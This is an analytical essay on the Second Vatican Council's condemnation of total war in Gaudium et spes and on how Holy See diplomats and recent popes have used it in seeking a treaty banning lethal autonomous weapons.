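# Gaudium et spes on total war and the Holy See's case against autonomous weapons

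## What the Council condemned in 1965

The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met in Rome from 1962 to 1965, closed with its longest document, *Gaudium et spes* (1965), the Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World. In paragraphs 79 to 82, the bishops condemned the destruction of whole cities in war and denounced the arms race. They were writing twenty years after Hiroshima and three years after the Cuban missile crisis.

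The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church and takes part in international diplomacy in its own right. It now asks states for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after activation without a further human decision. It also asks for a moratorium on developing and using them while states negotiate a treaty. Since 2025, Church documents have also applied the Council's words to weapons that use AI. How far can a judgement on bombed cities and nuclear arsenals apply to machines that choose targets?

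Much of the argument uses the terms of just war doctrine, the Catholic tradition on when a state may use force and how it must limit that force. (The doctrine's standing came into dispute in 2026.) Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants; theologians of the 1960s usually called it discrimination, or the immunity of noncombatants. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the military advantage. Older Catholic writing also uses proportion in a wider sense, to judge whether the evils of a whole war outweigh the wrong it responds to.

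### The four paragraphs

The bishops begin, in paragraph 79, by recalling the permanent force of natural law, the moral principles that in Catholic teaching bind everyone, whatever treaties their government has signed. They call actions that deliberately violate these principles criminal, along with orders to carry them out, and add that "blind obedience cannot excuse those who yield to them." The worst example they give is the methodical extermination of a people, nation or ethnic minority, and they praise those who openly resist anyone ordering it.

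In the same paragraph, the Council tells the many states that had signed conventions on wounded soldiers and prisoners to honour and improve them, a duty it assigns especially to "government officials and experts". This passage is the closest in the four paragraphs to a campaign for a new weapons convention, though the bishops name no weapon here.

The bishops also accept that governments may defend their people once they have exhausted peaceful means, as long as no international authority has the competence and strength to keep the peace. The outbreak of war does not make everything fair between the parties. *JustSouth Quarterly* (2017) finds that the document recognises two Catholic traditions, just war and pacifism. Paragraph 79 gives more weight to just war, since states keep their right to fight, while the bishops ask lawmakers to treat conscientious objectors humanely if they agree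 to serve in some other way.

In paragraph 80, Gaudium et spes warns that acts of war with "scientific weapons" can bring massive and indiscriminate destruction, far beyond legitimate defence, and that full use of the great powers' arsenals would mean almost total slaughter on both sides. This compels "an evaluation of war with an entirely new attitude." The bishops then adopt recent popes' condemnations of total war and add a declaration of their own. They do not define total war separately, but their declaration suggests that it is war that includes acts aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities or wide areas with their people.

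The Council then warned that modern war gives those who possess such weapons "a kind of occasion" for committing these crimes, and that "a certain inexorable chain of events" can push people into atrocious decisions. In *The Vatican Council on Modern War* (1966), the Protestant ethicist Paul Ramsey argued that an "occasion" does not compel anyone, and that the bishops' plea to officials and commanders to weigh their responsibility assumes those people can still choose. That seems right, since it would be pointless to warn someone who had already lost control.

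In paragraph 81, the bishops describe deterrence without ruling on it. Arsenals discourage attack, they note, and many people think this is the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort" for now. But "whatever be the facts about this method of deterrence," they say, the arms race is not a safe way to a steady peace. It aggravates the causes of war, and governments spend extravagant sums on ever newer weapons while the world's miseries go without an adequate remedy. The bishops condemn the race itself, partly for what it does to the poor, whether or not the weapons are ever used.

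In paragraph 82 of Gaudium et spes, the Council looks toward a time when nations can outlaw all war by consent. It says this requires a universal public authority with effective power to protect security, justice and rights. Until then, existing international bodies must work on common security. Disarmament should go forward "at an equal pace according to agreement" rather than unilaterally, with workable safeguards.

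### The sentence on cities

The strongest words are in paragraph 80, which deals with acts of war "aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities" or of wide regions and the people living there. The bishops call any such act a crime against God and man that merits "unequivocal and unhesitating condemnation." The Council seldom used the word "condemnation." The Patheos blog post *Analysis of "Gaudium et spes" Regarding Nuclear Strikes* points out that a footnote in the 1966 English edition remarks on its rarity.

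The sentence condemns an act and names no weapon. The act must aim to destroy a city or region along with the people in it, and it must be indiscriminate, striking soldiers and civilians alike. A fleet of bombers with incendiaries can commit this crime, and so can an army with ordinary artillery and enough time. A nuclear depth charge used against a submarine in mid-ocean does not obviously fall under it. Scale matters too. A strike on a bus full of civilians violates the principle of distinction and may be murder, but it is not the crime that paragraph 80 describes.

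The text was misread from the start. The day after the proclamation, the *New York Times* reported that it called the use of nuclear weapons of mass destruction a crime against God and man. Ramsey objected that the reporter had merged the condemnation with the factual sentences before it. He noted that the bishops wrote of "scientific" and never of "nuclear" weapons, so the principle governs every kind of arms. Ramsey was not a neutral reader, since he had defended noncombatant immunity for years and admitted that he might be "inordinately gratified" to find it at the centre of the text. But the wording supports him on this point.

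The English text of the condemnation on the Vatican's website contains a slip. It refers to the destruction "of entire cities of extensive areas", which would cover only cities. The Council's Latin has *urbium integrarum vel amplarum regionum*, entire cities *or* extensive regions. The Latin verb is also a little looser than the English one. *Tendit* describes where an act is heading, while "aimed" suggests what somebody intended. One could argue from the Latin that the condemnation covers an attack certain to wipe out a city even if the commander meant to destroy only the railway yard, though the verb alone cannot settle the question.

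The same English version omits a whole sentence from paragraph 79. In the Latin, the bishops state that military power does not make every military or political use of it lawful. This is their plainest remark on the difference between having a weapon and being free to use it. Ramsey found the omission in the translation that the *New York Times* printed, and he also found that it added the words "by the same token", which have no basis in the Latin.

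The word "trap" in the English version of paragraph 81 is partly the translator's choice. The Latin calls the arms race *gravissimam plagam humanitatis*, a most grievous wound or plague on humanity. (A rarer Latin word with the same spelling means a hunting net, which may be the source of "trap".) Paragraph numbering also differs between editions of *Gaudium et spes*. The Vatican's English prints the passage on a universal authority under 81, while the Latin and another English edition have it under 82, so citations of different paragraphs may refer to the same lines.

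### The dispute over the draft

In a note to paragraph 80, the Council identifies the papal condemnations it adopts: two addresses by Pius XII from 1954, John XXIII's 1963 encyclical *Pacem in terris*, and Paul VI's speech to the United Nations on 4 October 1965. Ramsey thought the reference "more than a little misleading". Recent popes had mainly asked whether a war was defensive and whether its evils were out of proportion. The Council repeated both tests but put discrimination between combatants and civilians above them, so that even a purely defensive war may not include destroying a city with its people.

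Pius XII had used another test, which remains in the final text only through that footnote. In the first of the 1954 addresses, he ruled out atomic, biological and chemical methods if they "entirely escape from the control of man", as quoted in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*. The Council's 1964 draft, as printed in *Questions For Vatican II*, applied the same test and called the use of nuclear weapons "most wicked" because their effects "cannot be reasonably regulated by men".

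That draft met objections in November 1964. Philip Hannan, then an auxiliary bishop in Washington, answered that scientists could now calculate and control the effects. Archbishop George Beck of Liverpool thought that some targets, for instance in outer space, could be legitimate. Both had found a real weakness, because the bishops had based a moral verdict on a technical claim that an engineer could overturn. Bishop John Taylor of Stockholm proposed in writing that they rest the case on the protection of innocent life, and the revision of 1965 did so, dropping the test of whether a weapon's effects could be controlled. Present-day arguments about weapons also concern human control, but Pius XII and the drafters of 1964 were worried about control over blast and fallout, not about who picks the target.

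The longer dispute was over deterrence. The revised draft of 1965 stated that possessing these weapons as a deterrent could not be called immoral in itself so long as international bodies were unable to keep the peace. In the October debate, several English prelates asked the Council to strike the clause. Bishop Charles Grant of Northampton gave the sharpest reason. He argued that if destroying a city is a crime, then by the ordinary rules of moral theology intending to destroy it is also illicit, whatever the purpose or provocation, and that the balance of terror rests on that intention.

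The Council removed the clause and did not replace it with Grant's conclusion. Time magazine later wrote that American and European bishops had persuaded the Council to accept deterrence "grudgingly". This overstates the text, which leaves the matter at "whatever be the facts". Ramsey, more carefully, found nothing in the paragraph that makes deterrence morally impermissible. But not banning deterrence is weaker than permitting it, and the final text contains no answer to Grant.

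Hannan, by now Archbishop of New Orleans, made a last attempt to change the draft in the Council's closing weeks. Time reported that he objected to its "stern condemnation of atomic weapons" and to how little importance it gave to their power to keep the peace. Ramsey, working from newspaper reports, counted eleven prelates in Hannan's group, five of them American. The group understood the draft to teach that growing nuclear stocks make war more likely, and wanted the Council to declare the opposite. Bishop Joseph Schröffer and Archbishop Gabriel-Marie Garrone replied for the drafters that the text nowhere condemned possession of nuclear weapons as immoral.

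Nearly 500 fathers still voted against the chapter on 4 December, but only 75 voted against the whole constitution, with about 2,300 in favour, at the public session of 7 December, which Georgetown University's *Vatican II* gives as the date of the final formal vote. The drafters' reply remains the best evidence that the majority thought it was condemning certain acts and leaving open the question of possessing weapons.

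### From acts to a class of weapons

The first large-scale application of the Council's condemnation came from the United States. *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the US bishops' conference's pastoral letter on nuclear arms, sets out a presumption against war, a right of defence against unjust aggression and a rejection of all offensive war. Explicitly citing the Council, it then states that no one may ever use "nuclear or conventional weapons" to wipe out entire cities or wide regions without distinction. The letter adds nuclear weapons by name but lists conventional ones beside them, so the rule still covers acts rather than a particular type of weapon.

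The letter also judged concrete policies, but those judgments carried less authority. Christianity Today reported in *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* that John Paul II had asked the drafting committee to separate official Church teaching from its practical application, which does not bind in the same way. The bishops wrote that they spoke "as moral teachers, not as technical experts." Hannan, a paratroop chaplain in the Second World War, opposed this document too.

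The American bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only conditionally. In 1998, fifteen years later, a group of them restated the condition in a declaration that the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1998) has republished. They said deterrence could have some moral legitimacy, but only if the goal was nuclear disarmament, and they judged that "this legitimacy is now lacking." They spoke for themselves and not for the whole conference, and others could dispute their reading of the facts, but they were applying a condition the conference had set.

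Pope Francis went further on 10 November 2017 and condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use. In the *National Catholic Reporter*'s coverage, one commentator explained the change through the idea of an interim ethic, in which tolerating deterrence makes sense only as a stage on the way to disarmament and cannot continue "indefinitely".

Paragraph 80 condemns an act, and extending that judgment to the weapon or its possession takes further premises. To condemn the weapon itself, the American bishops had to add that its use would inflict massive and indiscriminate destruction. To condemn possession as well, Catholic teaching needed something like Grant's argument about intention, which it set aside while disarmament was promised and took up when the promise looked empty. Both premises can be disputed. Someone who believes in small, accurate warheads will reject the claim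 about destruction, much as Hannan did in 1964, and a defender of deterrence will deny that someone who prevents war by threatening an act bears the guilt of committing it.

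## How the Holy See built its case in Geneva, 2013–2024

The Holy See took its case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that opened for signature in 1981. It has separate protocols for different types of weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and the explosives that wars leave behind. A ban on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 123 parties to the treaty, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The states most able to build such weapons therefore take part, but the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

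In 2013 the parties agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons, and they held an informal expert meeting each spring from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 they replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, which first met in November 2017. Neither the meetings nor the GGE had the power to negotiate a treaty. The GGE could make recommendations, and for 2020 and 2021 its task was to propose a "normative and operational framework", according to Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). That phrase could cover anything from a ban to a code of conduct.

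The GGE's mandate ran out in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) thought the parties had to choose between opening negotiations on a protocol and leaving the CCW to negotiate elsewhere. They did neither, and Vatican News' *Geneva* (2021) reported that the review conference that December ended without agreement and renewed the mandate.

The Holy See is a full party to the CCW. Its representative in Geneva is called a Permanent Observer because the Holy See is not a member of the United Nations, but within the convention he can file working papers and block consensus, as any other party's representative can. In a December 2016 speech published by Vatican Radio (2016), Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič spoke of what "we, as States parties" must strive for.

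### From drones to a prohibition

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, Jurkovič's predecessor, first raised the subject on 14 November 2013. His speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), was mostly about drones because autonomous weapons would have their own working group in 2014, according to comments that Just Security published with the text. The Holy See later applied several of his points about drones to autonomous weapons. He said that a pre-programmed system has no innate capacity to tell right from wrong, that automation blurs who is accountable, and that a side risking few of its own people may find war more attractive.

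At the first expert meeting, on 13 May 2014, Tomasi asked whether well-programmed machines could "truly replace humans in decisions over life and death" and answered that they could not. Even if programmers could build an "ethical governor" that complied with distinction and proportionality, he said, the weapon would still lack meaningful human involvement. He also cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for acting early. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) carries the text. That November, in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (2014), Tomasi asked only for a renewed mandate, though he called the matter "larger than the scope of the CCW".

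By April 2015 Tomasi wanted a prohibition. In the speech that Vatican Radio (2015) published, he based it less on autonomy than on the combination of lethal capacity and a possible loss of effective human control. In a longer paper submitted at the same meeting, his mission noted that the ban would also cover some weapons that were not fully autonomous, if their operators could lose control of them.

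*The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2017) collected this paper and three other early documents for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic body near Geneva. De La Rochefoucauld, the foundation's director, conceded in her introduction that Catholic social teaching had not addressed these weapons. She thought its general principles could answer most of the questions they raised, and she drew those principles mainly from *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment and technology.

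In the 2015 paper the mission called it "fundamentally immoral" to use a weapon whose behaviour its users cannot completely control. This resembles Pius XII's 1954 test, which the Council dropped in favour of protecting innocent life. The mission did not cite him, so the link is an inference. The mission's standard shares the earlier test's weakness, because an engineer can always claim that the weapon is now under control. The mission replied that computing theory rules out an absolute guarantee for any program, and that bugs and hackers remain. That is true, but armies have no absolute guarantee of how artillery shells will behave either.

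### The Council's sentence on trust

On 7 April 2016 the mission filed a second working paper, which defined human control strictly. Someone must be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time, all the machine's possible behaviours must be well known, and its surroundings must be "perfectly circumscribed and known", a condition few battlefields would meet. The lawyer Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, interprets the definition as excluding even human-supervised machines if they act too fast for the supervisor to intervene.

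In the same paper, the mission quoted the Council as saying that "Peace must be born of mutual trust between nations" and not of the terror of weapons. It cited "Gaudium et Spes 81", but the sentence comes from the passage on outlawing war, which is paragraph 82 in the Latin text. The mission used it in a point about arms races, asking whether one nation can trust another that is able to watch and strike it constantly at no risk to itself. It did not use the condemnation of destroyed cities in paragraph 80. It also left out the words that follow the quoted sentence, on disarming at an equal pace and by agreement, which would have suited a treaty conference.

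The mission also quoted Paul VI's October 1965 speech to the United Nations, one of the texts the Council cites in its note on total war. Again it chose lines about harms other than killing, in which the pope said that terrible weapons give people nightmares and use up money even before anyone fires them.

Four days later, Jurkovič repeated the sentence on mutual trust almost word for word, without quotation marks and without mentioning the Council. Delegates who had not read the working paper could not have known where the sentence came from.

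The new argument in his speech was for prevention. He argued that states had usually banned or controlled weapons only after a disaster, citing nuclear and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines. He urged the parties to prohibit autonomous weapons before armies had them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded that delegates at that meeting generally agreed such weapons did not yet exist. In December he called the creation of the GGE "the least that the CCW can do".

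That December speech separately addressed explosive weapons in populated areas. Jurkovič cited UN figures for 2015 that put civilians at as many as 92 per cent of those killed or injured by these weapons in such areas. This subject is much closer to what the bishops of 1965 had in mind than anything he said about robots, but he did not mention the Council there either.

### Looking for a legal footing

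The Holy See objected on moral grounds, and from 2018 its diplomats tried to give that objection a legal basis. They used the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and appears in the CCW's preamble. Where no treaty rule applies, the clause still protects civilians and combatants under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". According to Mauri, the Holy See alluded to the clause in its April 2018 statement to the GGE and named it in August. He thinks the clause can bind states where no treaty rule exists. Other lawyers disagree, and nobody has yet treated a weapon as illegal under the clause alone.

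In November 2017 Jurkovič also warned against giving robots legal personality, since to a machine a human being is only "a set of numbers among others". The Catholic Register's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018) reports that in April 2018 he asked for a traceable record of who had used force. In November 2018 he repeated the call for a ban, as Glatz reported in *Vatican official*. In March 2019, by McIntyre's account, he told the GGE that removing human agency damages the foundation of law as well as ethics.

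The Holy See filed working paper CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3 for the review conference of December 2021. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a title that borrows the wording of the GGE's task. Monsignor John Putzer, the Holy See's chargé d'affaires, addressed the conference on 15 December. Zengarini reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* that Putzer asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent" human supervision. By "consistent" he meant that a weapon must never be able to contradict the purpose its human authority has set. He also renewed a call for negotiations and, in the meantime, a moratorium on development and use.

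Putzer's other proposal was an international organisation for artificial intelligence that would ensure the right of all states to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". The phrase closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that join. Presumably the Holy See had a similar bargain in mind, in which states would accept restraint on weapons in return for access to the technology for peaceful uses.

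In 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Holy See's foreign minister, again called for treaty talks and a moratorium. In March 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then the representative in Geneva, pressed the GGE to keep human beings in control (Merlo, 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*). On 14 June 2024 Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He urged them to reconsider autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with "ever greater and proper human control" (Holy See, 2024).

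Balestrero quoted that passage to the GGE on 26 August. In *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero, Permanent Observer to the United Nations* (2024), he asked for a "solid legally binding instrument" and an immediate moratorium, and complained that battlefields were turning into testing grounds. In another statement at the UN that year, the Holy See backed the secretary-general's call to conclude a treaty by 2026.

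### The argument from moral agency

The central argument starts from two rules of attack, distinction and proportionality, which an officer has to use judgement to apply. In 2016 the mission was willing to assume that a machine might get distinction right, but not proportionality, which involves weighing things that nobody can quantify. In 2015 it had called the necessary skill prudence, an old term that in Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas means applying general norms to particular cases. A prudent person sometimes breaks the letter of a rule to save its spirit, and the mission asked how anyone could program a system to transgress its own rules.

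That was a good question to ask about software built from explicit rules, but it has less force against systems that learn their behaviour from data. The mission made the opposite complaint about those systems, that nobody can predict what they will do. Jurkovič covered both complaints in 2018 when he warned against machines that manage questions of life "rigidly or randomly". Still, better machines could invalidate an argument about what machines can't do.

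The next step in the argument depends less on how well the weapons perform. Balestrero adopted Francis's distinction between a choice and a decision. A machine makes technical choices among options, but a person can also decide, which in ethics means considering, besides the outcomes, "the values at stake and the duties that derive from those values". On this view, even a weapon that always picked the right target would not be a responsible agent, and leaving the killing to it would remove the person who ought to answer for the death.

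A human is still involved when an autonomous weapon is used, because a commander launches it. In 2014 Tomasi spoke of an "accountability vacuum" that makes it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable. A year later his mission accepted that final responsibility lies with whoever put the machine into action, and quoted the legal maxim that a person who acts through another acts himself. It now worried that commanders would use bugs, design faults and scrambled signals as excuses. The 2015 argument is easier to defend, but good records and strict liability would partly answer it.

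In 2015 the mission also discussed intention, which those remedies would not supply. The principle of double effect allows an act with both good and bad consequences only if the agent intends the good ones. When an autonomous weapon kills, somebody intended the operation, but perhaps nobody considered that particular death. This problem is harder to solve through engineering. The objection may also apply too broadly, since a gunner shelling map coordinates does not consider each victim either.

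Tomasi also wanted a person there because a person can show mercy. He said in 2014 that human beings are averse to killing and sometimes hold back. Defenders of these weapons answer that frightened soldiers also kill civilians whom a machine might spare. Mauri is sympathetic to Tomasi's argument but points out that the law doesn't require anyone to spare a legitimate target, so the argument has moral but not legal force.

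### Easier wars, distance and swarms

The other arguments concern consequences. Tomasi warned that when one side has "no casualties or tales of horror", its government faces less political pressure at home over going to war. This is plausible, but it also applies to cruise missiles and piloted drones, and it does not bear on whether a machine may select a target.

On 3 April 2024 the Holy See's delegation in New York added, quoting Francis, that remote control has produced a "cold and detached approach" to war (*Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, 2024). But in 2013 Tomasi had cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots suffered what the military calls burnout, so distance had evidently not made them indifferent. An autonomous weapon would remove the pilot altogether, so the pope's point is perhaps stronger for these weapons than for the remote-controlled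 ones he was describing.

On 3 August 2021, the mission told the GGE that swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones in urban areas could put civilians at high risk, according to Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021). The mission said that training on limited data might bias the drones' choice of targets, and that a self-learning system might "deviate" into attacking non-combatants to maximise efficiency. National Catholic Register's *Vatican* (2021) also quotes the mission on "indiscriminate effects, in stark contradiction" with humanitarian law.

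The Holy See's case in Geneva comes close to paragraph 80 of Gaudium et spes on cities and indiscriminate harm. But the mission was worried about machines making mistakes, while the Council's words fit a swarm of autonomous weapons deliberately sent to empty a city of its people.

### Where the diplomats cite the Council

The table covers the statements and papers of 2013 to 2016 and three statements from 2024, including their notes.

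| Date | Speaker or document | Use of the Council | Other thinkers and Church sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2013 | Tomasi | None | None |
| 13 May 2014 | Tomasi, in Vatican Radio's text | None | None |
| 13 November 2014 | Tomasi | None | None |
| 16 April 2015 | Tomasi's speech and the mission's paper | None | Aristotle, Aquinas and Levinas; in the paper also Ricoeur and John XXIII |
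| 7 April 2016 | The mission's working paper | Quotes the sentence on mutual trust by name | Paul VI |
| 11 April 2016 | Jurkovič | Repeats the sentence without attribution | None |
| 12 December 2016 | Jurkovič, in Vatican Radio's text | None | Francis |
| 3 April 2024 | Delegation in New York | None | Francis |
| 2024, before November | Holy See on conventional weapons | None | Francis |
| 26 August 2024 | Balestrero | None | Francis, and the Holy See's own 2021 paper |

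For the years between, Mauri quotes from the GGE statements of 2017 to 2019, and none of those passages mentions the Council. He makes a link to it himself in a note, where he draws on another scholar, Ivan Santus, and quotes paragraph 79 to support the view that humanitarian law binds both sides in a war, however just their cause. That view concerns the law of war in general, not autonomous weapons. He also uses the faulty English version that Ramsey complained about, which omits a sentence on the limits of military power that would have helped him.

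## 2025: the Council's words applied to AI weapons, and whether they fit

On 28 January 2025 two departments of the Holy See, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis had approved two weeks earlier. Most of the note is about matters other than war, such as schools, medicine and work. The six paragraphs on warfare, 98 to 103, cite the Council several times, which the diplomats in Geneva had hardly ever done.

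### *Antiqua et nova* on war

The departments begin with the Council's teaching that peace is more than the absence of war. They quote a line from paragraph 78 of Gaudium et spes on respect for other nations, and a footnote cites paragraphs 77 to 82 as a whole. This background would suit a note on any weapon.

Paragraph 99 contains two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first is that they make war "more viable", which works against the principle that force is a last resort in self-defence. The departments cite the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, here. Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical repeats the point in an extract published by CCJR (2026), a body for Christian-Jewish relations. The second argument is that such weapons could multiply beyond human oversight and set off a destabilising arms race. The footnote for this argument cites paragraphs 80 and 81 of Gaudium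 et spes.

Paragraph 100 deals with lethal autonomous weapons by name. The departments describe them as a "cause for grave ethical concern" because the weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement, and repeat Francis's call to prohibit their use. The footnotes cite Francis and the Holy See's New York statement of April 2024, but not the Council.

Paragraph 101 cites the Council again, on a different danger. The departments write that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some AI researchers fear an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity. They then quote Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti* on technologies that give war "an uncontrollable destructive power over great numbers of innocent civilians", with a reference to paragraph 80. They call the Council's demand for "an entirely new attitude"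 to war more urgent than ever.

The departments apply the only words they quote from paragraph 80 of Gaudium et spes to the most speculative danger in the passage. They never quote its sentence on the destruction of cities. In paragraph 102 of their own document, they themselves say that the misuse of AI by malicious people is the more pressing worry.

They don't argue for the "small step" either. One possible argument is that a pilot can fly only so many drones, while one officer could launch thousands of autonomous ones, so the number of killings would no longer depend on how many people are willing to kill. That is a reason to fear large numbers of such weapons, but it has little bearing on a navy that owns twenty.

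### Leo XIV quotes the Council twice

Francis died in April 2025. On 18 June his successor, Leo XIV, ended the weekly audience in St Peter's Square with an appeal for peace. In *General Audience*, Leo XIV (2025) asked people to reject the temptation of "powerful and sophisticated weapons" and quoted the opening of paragraph 79, where the Council warns that the weapons of modern science may lead combatants to "barbarities far surpassing those of former ages".

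He did not mention AI or autonomy. "Sophisticated" may well include AI-guided weapons, but that is a guess. Five days before the appeal, Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iran, and Iran had responded with drones. Catholic News Service's *Pope* (2025) reported the appeal alongside his hope, voiced on 14 June, for a world free from the nuclear threat.

Leo XIV (2025) made the link explicit in December, in *Peace be with you all*, his message for the World Day of Peace. He quoted the end of paragraph 80, where the bishops warn that modern weapons expose their owners to the risk of "perpetrating crimes like these" and beg leaders to consider their responsibilities. "Reiterating the appeal of the Council Fathers", he then said that military AI has worsened the tragedy of war. He accused political and military leaders of shirking responsibility as they "delegate" decisions about life and death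 to machines, and called this a betrayal of the principles that protect every civilisation.

In the Council's text, "crimes like these" refers to the destruction of cities and regions, which the bishops have just condemned. Leo leaves out the condemnation, so a reader of his message will take the phrase to mean atrocities in general. His translation also differs from the one on the Vatican's website. It has "recently developed weapons" where the website has "modern scientific weapons", which makes the phrase easier to apply to AI. But it also has "acts of atrocity" where the website has "atrocious decisions", even though Leo goes on to talk about decisions.

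Even so, this use of paragraph 80 is the most convincing of the year. Leo complains that the people the bishops pleaded with are handing over their responsibility. His argument is based on that plea and does not depend on the condemnation.

### The comparison with landmines

The Holy See's diplomats at the UN in New York argued from humanitarian law and human control. On 22 May 2025 the Holy See called for an end to "indiscriminate weapons, landmines and cluster munitions". It then backed a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but under a separate heading, new technologies. On 17 October it said that these weapons "transgress every legal, security, humanitarian and, above all, ethical boundary". That claim is hard to reconcile with the request for a treaty, because weapons that already break every legal boundary would not need a new law.

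A week later, on 24 October, the Holy See's diplomats objected to some states' recent withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that anyone can set off a mine by accident, especially innocent civilians, and that "the same concern applies" to all weapons that operate without meaningful human control. They asked for a treaty on such weapons by the following year and told all states not to develop or use them in the meantime.

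The comparison with mines works well for the missing decision about whom to hit. A soldier who lays a mine has decided that somebody will be hit but not who, and an officer who launches an autonomous weapon may be in the same position. The comparison is weaker on discrimination, because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, whereas defenders of autonomous weapons promise better sensors. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the GGE, even uses mines to support the American case, since a mine that disarms itself after its military purpose has ended is safer than one that does not.

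### The four paragraphs, one at a time

The passage on criminal orders in paragraph 79 seems closely relevant to autonomous weapons, but neither *Antiqua et nova* nor Leo's two texts apply it to machines, so the connection is a reader's inference. The Council praises those who resist such orders, which a machine cannot do. A massacre by soldiers needs many people to go along with it, and any of them may refuse, warn the victims or testify later. With autonomous weapons, very few people might be needed to carry out the order.

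Soldiers have often gone along with massacres, and officers and engineers can still refuse. Engineers can also build limits into a weapon. The American paper describes a gun mount with programmable no-fire zones, though anyone who can program these zones can also delete them.

The same paragraph also gives officials and experts a duty to improve the conventions on war, and that duty falls on the people who sit in the GGE. This would support a new protocol without any argument about what machines are, though that too is an inference.

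In *Antiqua et nova* and Leo's December message, the Holy See itself links AI weapons to paragraph 80, but only to the sentences around the condemnation. Extending the condemnation to autonomous weapons goes further than either text. The Catechism, which repeats the condemnation, adds that modern weapons give their owners the opportunity for such crimes, "especially atomic, biological, or chemical weapons". The word "especially" allows for other weapons, though all three examples can kill everyone within reach.

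The use of AI in nuclear forces comes closest to the Council's subject. On 21 October 2025 the Holy See warned that AI in nuclear command and control shortens the time for decisions, reduces human oversight and makes miscalculation more likely. The Council's phrase "inexorable chain of events" fits this danger well, although the link is again a reader's inference. This problem is also separate from autonomous weapons, so a treaty on machines that select targets might not cover a warning system that produces bad advice for a president.

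*Antiqua et nova* cites paragraph 81, on the arms race, and the paragraph fits AI weapons well. The bishops' complaints about the causes of war and the harm to the poor apply however accurate the weapons are. On 25 September 2025 the Holy See described a new arms race in military AI that extends to missile defence and equipment in space. According to Leo's December message, world military spending rose 9.4 per cent in 2024, to 2,718 billion dollars.

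In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States called it premature to conclude that autonomous weapons lead to escalation, since responsible states had deployed them for years without that result. It also said a state that loses an unmanned craft but no lives may feel less need to retaliate. But the systems deployed in those years were mostly defensive, such as ship guns that shoot down missiles, so they offer little evidence about what happens when rivals race to field attack drones. The main limit of paragraph 81 is that it covers every arms race, so it gives as much reason to restrain tanks and submarines as autonomous weapons.

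In 2025 the Holy See cited paragraph 82 of *Gaudium et spes* only within the block reference in *Antiqua et nova*. In his December message Pope Leo called for stronger supranational institutions and took his words on mutual trust from John XXIII's *Pacem in terris*, which the Second Vatican Council also cites in its note on disarmament. The link between paragraph 82 and a treaty on autonomous weapons is therefore mostly an inference, but it is easy to draw because the bishops wanted disarmament by agreement.

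The Council's conditions for disarmament, an equal pace and workable safeguards, are harder to meet. A moratorium would meet the first if all states observed it together, but if only scrupulous states did, it would be the unilateral disarmament that the Council did not ask for. Safeguards are difficult because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a human decision.

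### The argument from precision

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept everything the Council said about indiscriminate attack and still reject a ban, because they think autonomy makes attacks more discriminate. In the 2018 paper the American officials argued that armies have their own reasons to want accuracy, since indiscriminate force is costly and wasteful. They cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which withstood seven years and hundreds of sorties by American aircraft before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. An accurate weapon can also carry a smaller warhead. One bomb then in development weighed about 200 pounds and could search for, classify and prioritise targets. Software might also alert commanders to civilians they had not known about. The officials concluded that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it.

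In its 2024 submission, the United States went further, arguing that a ban could harm civilians by leaving armies with "dumb" weapons, and that the law of war may even encourage "smart" ones where they are more accurate. It also cited the Martens Clause, which the Holy See's diplomats had used against autonomous weapons since 2018, but concluded that if a technology protects civilians, developing it is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

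If the Americans' account is accurate, paragraph 80 may even count in favour of autonomous weapons, because an air force that targets single vehicles instead of flattening districts has moved away from the act the Council condemned.

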